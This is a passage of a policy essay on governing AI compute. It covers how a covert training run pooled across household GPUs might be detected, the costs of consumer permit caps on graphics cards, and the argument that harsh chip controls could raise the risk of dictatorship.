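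Such a search could not work for consumer hardware, because the public owns roughly 7.4 billion devices. Even a search that found 98.5% of them would miss 111 million. One inspector spending a minute on each device would need about 60,000 working years.

Location checks don't help much either. Tavenner describes a study that compared five ways to locate AI chips and found only site visits and signal timing adequate. In signal timing, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, site visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

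Timing works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A laptop in a covert pool would still be on its owner's desk, so a location check would not reveal its covert use.

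### Signs of a large pooled effort

A covert training run the size of Grok 4's would be conspicuous if it were in one building. Banks would notice the payments, wholesalers would notice the graphics card orders, and electricity companies would notice the power use. Their combined records would be enough to justify an inspection.

A run on household machines would leave fainter traces. An RTX 5090 at full power uses about 4.6 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, less than a typical American electric car needs each day. The run's network traffic would be harder to interpret than its electricity use, because encryption hides the content and online backups also send data for hours at a time.

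Owners might be the first to notice that someone else is using their hardware. In 2013 an employee of ESEA, an online gaming league, added hidden Bitcoin-mining code to the program that its players had to install. The code ran on about 14,000 computers, but only for a couple of weeks before players noticed their graphics cards working hard for no apparent reason. People with office laptops may not watch their hardware as closely as gamers do.

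People who work on the project are the other likely source. Suppose that each of 500 insiders has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%.

If fear of prison made each person ten times less likely to talk, the chance that someone talks would fall to 22%. Governments can raise that chance by rewarding and protecting informants. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and in 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would also reward reports of chip smuggling. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that limits on the size of computing clusters are not enough on their own, and recommends adding memory thresholds, chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

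### False alarms

Each of these signs also has innocent causes, so even a very good detector would flag many people who had done nothing wrong. One that monitored all 300 million gaming machines in the world might catch 95% of those doing covert training and wrongly flag 1% of the rest.

Suppose first that a project is using 17,000 of the machines, enough for a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The detector flags about 16,000 of them, along with three million machines that aren't part of the project, so only about one flagged owner in 190 is involved. The total number of flags wouldn't reveal the project either, because a popular new game that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 300,000.

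If the project instead uses 15 million machines for a much larger run, the detector flags 14.25 million of them and 2.85 million others, so five in six flagged owners are part of the project. The number of flags also rises from three million to 17 million, so a government that saw only the national totals would know that something was wrong.

Mass monitoring would therefore be best at finding enormous projects, which are hard to hide anyway, and nearly useless against small ones. As algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer machines and becomes harder to detect.

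Governments could make the detector more sensitive, but this would flag more innocent people. Tang and Tran describe the same problem in cloud computing. If customers could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, regulators might have to lower their monitoring threshold tenfold. To link the parts of a job, cloud companies would have to compare payments, identities and working patterns across accounts. Most of those accounts would belong to academics, start-ups and ordinary firms.

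### Whether a check can spare other users' privacy

David Schneider-Joseph claims in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that this difficulty is fundamental. He writes that no known technical method can identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. He has advised the US government on chip export controls, and spent many months looking for such a method before deciding that there probably wasn't one.

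Schneider-Joseph contrasts AI chips with uranium, which in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the uranium and ignore the millions of people who use the electricity. But AI chips are themselves the general-purpose product, so an inspector who wants to rule out one use has to know something about all the others. Schneider-Joseph still accepts some export controls and customer checks.

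The best reply comes from a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which proposes equipment that would fit existing AI hardware and disclose only information both sides had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

One check would suit a data centre that says it only runs a finished model. The operator records the questions and answers, and the inspectors' equipment, which stays inside the building, reruns a random sample of the questions on the declared model. If the answers match, those chips were doing what the operator said. The inspectors learn whether the sample passed, but not who asked what.

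This design is a serious answer for data centres, although it is not yet a working system. It doesn't extend to homes, because it requires physical security, including control over who can enter. Secure hardware that reported its own use might eventually make checks possible there.

A rule for bulk buyers avoids the problem by regulating quantity instead of use, but it can't catch a project that borrows one machine from each of millions of households. Schneider-Joseph's claim therefore appears correct for consumer hardware. A cap on total sales is an exception only because it doesn't depend on knowing what people do with their devices.

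### Cheating by governments

All of these checks are weaker when a government is cheating. It can order a factory to falsify its test results, create front companies with convincing paperwork and imprison anyone who talks. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would both have access to the factories, which would make false records harder to maintain. Each side could also compare a factory's reported output with the silicon, memory and electricity it used.

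Under-reporting at a declared factory is a more realistic way to cheat than building a secret one. A secret factory would be the most thorough method, but it would be hard to hide because the Dutch company that makes the necessary lithography machines knows where it has delivered them. The safest course is for the regulator to assume that some under-reporting will succeed and set the cap lower to allow for it.

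The regulator would need to make the same allowance for smuggling. At the permit price used earlier, smuggling in an RTX 5090 would save $1,676, a strong temptation for something that fits in a suitcase. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in ten cigarettes sold worldwide is illegal. If the same share of consumer devices were illegal, a cap of 80 million would result in total sales of about 89 million. The regulator would have to issue only 72 million permits to keep the total at 80 million.

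A government could also cheat with machines its citizens already own. Every machine might have a valid permit, and factory inspectors would find nothing wrong. To detect this, other countries would have to rely on spies, defectors and independent experts who examine software. If all of those failed, the only remaining protection would be the cap on unverified compute.

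## Weighing the costs to owners, researchers and the public

A cap on consumer compute would mostly affect people who have never considered training a frontier model. How much they would lose would depend on the price of permits, how manufacturers changed the chips, and whether governments later gave up their new powers.

### Who would pay

The table compares the cost of permits at 25 cents per point of TPP, the rate in the earlier example, with the lowest US prices that TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) found in August.

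| Card | Launch price | August 2026 price | Permit charge | Charge as share of August price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | $249 | $300 | $210 | 70% |
| RTX 5060 | $299 | $450 | $307 | 68% |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | $800 | $494 | 62% |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,550 | $900 | 58% |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $4,900 | $1,676 | 34% |

The charge would be highest, relative to price, for people who buy the cheapest cards. An RTX 5090 is about eight times as fast as an RTX 5050, so it would need eight times as many permits, but in August it cost sixteen times as much. If the scheme exempted cards with a TPP below 2,000, buyers of the first three cards in the table would not pay the charge.

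Graphics card prices have kept rising since August. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that they had risen 35% in three months, and that the cheapest RTX 5050 in the US had gone from $310 to $420 in one month. By late October an RTX 5080 cost $2,000 (Stockton, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, 2026).

Memory prices have risen mainly because AI data centres are buying up memory chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must have been about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that imply a further rise of 8 to 31% during 2027.

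A permit charge would not always add to these increases. In the invented market with 80 million permits, a device costs $1,000 to make and a permit costs $250. If higher memory prices raised the production cost to $1,250, people would buy only 80 million devices even without a cap, so permits would be worth nothing. A $250 tax would still apply, raising the price to $1,500 and reducing sales to 67 million. During a shortage, a cap is therefore better for buyers than a tax.

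Sellers might also absorb part of the charge on the RTX 5090, the most expensive card. TechSpot estimated that a tripling of memory prices would add at least $250 to a card with 16 gigabytes, which suggests about $500 for the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. The rest of its $2,900 price rise probably reflects scarcity, and sellers could give up some of that margin before losing buyers. Higher memory costs explain most of the RTX 5060's price rise, so its buyers would probably pay nearly all of the charge.

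A freelance 3D artist who kept an RTX 5090 for five years would pay about $28 a month for the permits, which is annoying but bearable for someone who earns a living with the card. A small studio with 20 of the cards would have to pay $33,500 at the start.

University researchers would find it harder to pass the cost on. Bornstein and Bedi argue that expensive computing has already pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins of AI research. A laboratory with eight RTX 5090s would pay another $13,400 for permits. Governments could exempt universities, but a covert project would then try to get a university to buy cards for it. Governments could more safely refund the permits for cards that a university kept in a building open to inspectors, since that compute would no longer be unverified.

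In India, the price of the cheapest RTX 5050 rose from ₹28,800 in July to ₹44,000 in August (about $490 at the exchange rate earlier in the year). The $210 charge would equal about 27 days of economic output per person in India and less than one day in the United States. India's government could auction the permits for devices sold there and share the money equally. Most Indians would gain, because they don't buy gaming cards, but a student who needed one would still be worse off.

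### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that regulation can do harm in two ways. It can deprive people of something they want, and enforcing it can harm other parts of life, as when the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock police raids and enriched Mexican cartels. He argues that Plan A's rules for AI chips would do little harm of either kind, and that ordinary buyers would face a temporary tax at most and never need a licence.

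Alexander also points out that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, if a tax added 25% to the price of a computer, buyers would have to wait only seven or eight months to get the same performance at the original price. But prices for gamers have recently risen, and an RTX 5060 now costs 50% more than it did at launch.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares the rules for AI chips with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and guard against theft. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and companies keep developing new versions of controlled stimulants. Alexander admits that doctors and patients face a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and "occasional crippling shortages", but he sees no sign that the rules have produced a dictatorship.

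The comparison with Xanax works well for data centres, which, like pharmacies, are few and professionally run, but less well for laptops. A patient needs a doctor's permission to buy Xanax, and the pharmacy records the sale in a state database. Applying the same rule to computers would mean requiring buyers to have a licence, which Alexander says nobody would need. Plan A would copy only the part of the drug-control system that applies to factories.

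Adderall is a better guide than Xanax to what a cap on unverified compute might do, because the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of Adderall's active ingredient companies may make each year and gives each manufacturer its own quota. A shortage began in October 2022, and the government later said that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed that year. Patients went without the drug, and officials had to ask companies to give up quota they didn't need. Tradable permits would reduce that problem, because a company that couldn't use its permits could sell them to one that could.

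Checking each laptop buyer would achieve very little, because one laptop adds practically nothing to a pooled training run. It makes more sense to check each patient who is prescribed pills, since a single bottle can kill the person who takes it. This difference supports Alexander's view that consumer rules could be much lighter than the rules for medicines.

### Control over one's own machine

Many owners would mind a redesigned chip more than a tax. Owners pay a tax once, but a chip with built-in rules about which programs may run stays in the machine for years, and the manufacturer may be able to change those rules in an update. It might block AI training at first, and later block an encryption program that a government disliked or software that competed with its own.

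Regulators could avoid most of this by exempting only chips that lack the circuits for fast training, such as an RTX 5090 without its matrix circuits. The owner could run any program on such a card, and nobody could change the card remotely. But it would do matrix arithmetic about eight times more slowly, so a student's ten-hour training run could take more than three days. For that reason, ordinary cards should stay on sale to anyone willing to pay for the permits.

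### Thresholds that stay put

A limit that affects only data centres today could cover home computers later. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in an unregistered cluster, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If prices fell 30% a year, the same performance would cost about $14,000 by 2035, which a keen hobbyist could afford. Similarly, if laptops and phones improved by 20% a year, the scheme that exempts devices with a TPP below 2,000 would no longer exempt a cheap gaming laptop after about five years, or an ordinary iPhone after about eleven.

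Governments have a mixed record of updating such limits. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under American export limits meant for supercomputers, and Washington raised the limits within months. But the $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash transactions has not changed since the early 1970s, when it was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Alexander mentions bank surveillance to show how much monitoring people already accept, but the reporting rule also shows how inflation can extend monitoring to smaller transactions without a vote.

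The law could link the threshold to the market, for example by setting it at five times the performance of a typical new gaming card. That would protect ordinary owners permanently if regulators measured danger against the best legal models. But if the definition of danger were fixed, safety would require a lower threshold just as owners expected a higher one, a conflict that careful drafting can't resolve.

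### Dependence on cloud companies

People who can't afford a capable computer will rent one from a cloud company, which can raise its prices, read their files or close their accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute. A memory shortage is already pushing people towards the cloud. According to Tom's Guide's *‘Personal computing as we know it is dead’*, the research firm TrendForce expects AI to take 70% of the world's memory production this year.

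Privacy is one of the main reasons to run AI at home. Alexander recalls that after a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Many people would wish they had, but the case also shows that company staff may read what users tell a chatbot. Running a model on a private computer avoids that.

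Plan A would protect some cloud users through zero data retention, which means the company keeps no record of what they ask. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that consumers worldwide would share only 100,000 H100e with full protection, while up to 100 billion H100e would have none. It also objects that the US and China could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else.

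In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that the plan would still work without its ban on new open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use. This concession matters to people who run AI at home, because they need new models as well as hardware. Alexander doubts that anyone would still give away frontier models in 2030 if each cost $10 billion to train.

The plan's other safeguard is competition. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, and worries that a government might ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research. A well-designed exempt chip would protect home users more directly, since it could run a model for one person at nearly full speed.

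### Powers that outlive their purpose

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that Plan A treats concentrated power as a corporate problem, although the worst abuses in history usually depended on the state. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's argument that the inspection system would detect countries that cheat on the deal but not governments that abuse it.

The reply is that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and can use emergency production powers or export controls against an AI company. Plan A would let the public and other countries see more of what the government sees. This reply is only partly convincing, because a legal power that officials rarely use is less dangerous than one that has its own staff and equipment and is used every day.

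The same concern applies less strongly to consumer permits, because a sales cap doesn't require information about how people use their computers. But a cap does create an agency and a source of revenue, and both tend to last. For example, the United States first taxed long-distance phone calls in 1898 to help pay for its war with Spain and, after several repeals and revivals, stopped only in 2006.

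In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A consumer cap could therefore outlast the agreement that justified it. An expiry date would help, but legislators can keep extending it. Congress put a four-year limit on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 but renewed them until 2020. Returning all the permit revenue to the public would also help, because no department would lose money when the cap ended.

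### Whether harsh controls could raise the risk

Most of these objections weigh lost freedom against greater safety, but David Schneider-Joseph argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that severe controls could make the world less safe. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power and might use it to make their rule permanent. Schneider-Joseph thinks this is especially likely while democracy is weakening in many places, and that the result could be worse than human extinction because it might include vast suffering.

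The argument can be written as a condition. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of an AI catastrophe without controls and with them, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a permanent dictatorship. If a dictatorship would be w times as bad as the catastrophe, controls are worthwhile only when

p₀ − p₁ > w × (r₁ − r₀).

Suppose an AI catastrophe and a dictatorship are equally bad, and controls cut the chance of the catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The controls would then be worthwhile only if they added less than ten percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship. Schneider-Joseph gives no figures but thinks the added danger is probably much greater than the danger avoided.

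Supporters of controls reply that r₀ is already high, because if AI companies keep racing, one of them, or the government behind it, may end up with more power than any treaty body would. The AI Futures Project thinks the danger of mass surveillance is greater under most alternatives than under Plan A. If so, r₁ is lower than r₀, and the controls reduce both dangers. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A has real drawbacks but objects to calling every restriction authoritarian. Alexander adds that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan before the danger is much clearer.

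Some people think p₀ is so high that almost any controls would be worthwhile. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written and would rather completely shut down the push towards superintelligence. On that view, a moderate increase in the risk of dictatorship matters little, because the default outcome is disaster.

Controls can also raise p₁. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a country or company that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week.

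Nobody has good estimates for these probabilities, so the formula can't settle the dispute, but it shows why limits on consumer hardware should have to pass a stricter test than limits on data centres. If pooled home computers accounted for a hundredth of a 10% risk, a perfect consumer cap would remove only 0.1 percentage points. A slight increase in the chance of a dictatorship would cancel that out. Putting government-controlled locks on computers in billions of homes might cause such an increase, though counting laptops at a factory would hardly affect the chance.

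### What a regulator could try first

The cheapest step is to monitor sales and leave prices alone. Market researchers already publish estimates, and reports from factories would make them more reliable. For now, monitoring would probably show that consumer production, in numbers of devices, is moving away from the doubling that would trigger Plan A's cap. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) cites TrendForce figures showing that laptop shipments fell 14% in the third quarter of 2026, with another 9% fall expected in the fourth. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that smartphone production is shrinking too.

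A rule that bulk purchases be reported would demand less of buyers than the bulk licences discussed earlier, but it would also miss machines that people already own. A studio or university department that bought more than 38 RTX 5090s in a year would have to fill in a form and might have to show an inspector where the cards were.

Governments could delay the release of dangerous models to guard against misuse on a single computer. According to Alexander, the US government has already temporarily banned one closed model, Claude Fable, because of fears about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back once Anthropic had promised more safeguards. A delay is more valuable for open-weight models, because their release is permanent, but it is also a greater loss to researchers and home users who depend on them. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so delaying them would need Beijing's cooperation.

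Better defences would reduce the harm from attacks, whichever model or computer the attacker used. Governments could pay for repairs to widely used software and require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Even Krier, who otherwise prefers trial and error, accepts precautions for a few risks such as biosecurity. Better defences would be worth having even if no covert project existed. They would not stop a state from training a frontier model in secret, but they would leave it fewer easy targets.

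The table puts these measures beside the stronger ones.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting consumer devices at the factory | Paperwork for at most a few hundred companies | Early warning of rapid growth | Complete |
| Reporting bulk purchases | Forms and some inspections for studios and universities | Exposes large stores of gaming cards | High, if the law requires officials to delete old records |
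| Delaying dangerous open-weight models | Later access for researchers and home users | Time to repair software before attackers get the model | Governments can end a delay at any time, but nobody can undo a release |
| Stronger defences against misuse | Public money | Less harm from any attacker | Little reason to reverse |
| Cap or tax on consumer compute | Higher prices, hardest on poorer buyers | Fewer home machines for a covert project to use | Quick in law, but agencies and revenue tend to last |
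| Chips without fast training circuits | Slower training at home and some loss in games | Makes each device less useful to a covert project | New designs take years, and chips already sold stay slow |
| Chips with remotely controlled locks | Owners lose control of their machines | Could block training while allowing other uses | Low, because the locks remain for the life of the device |
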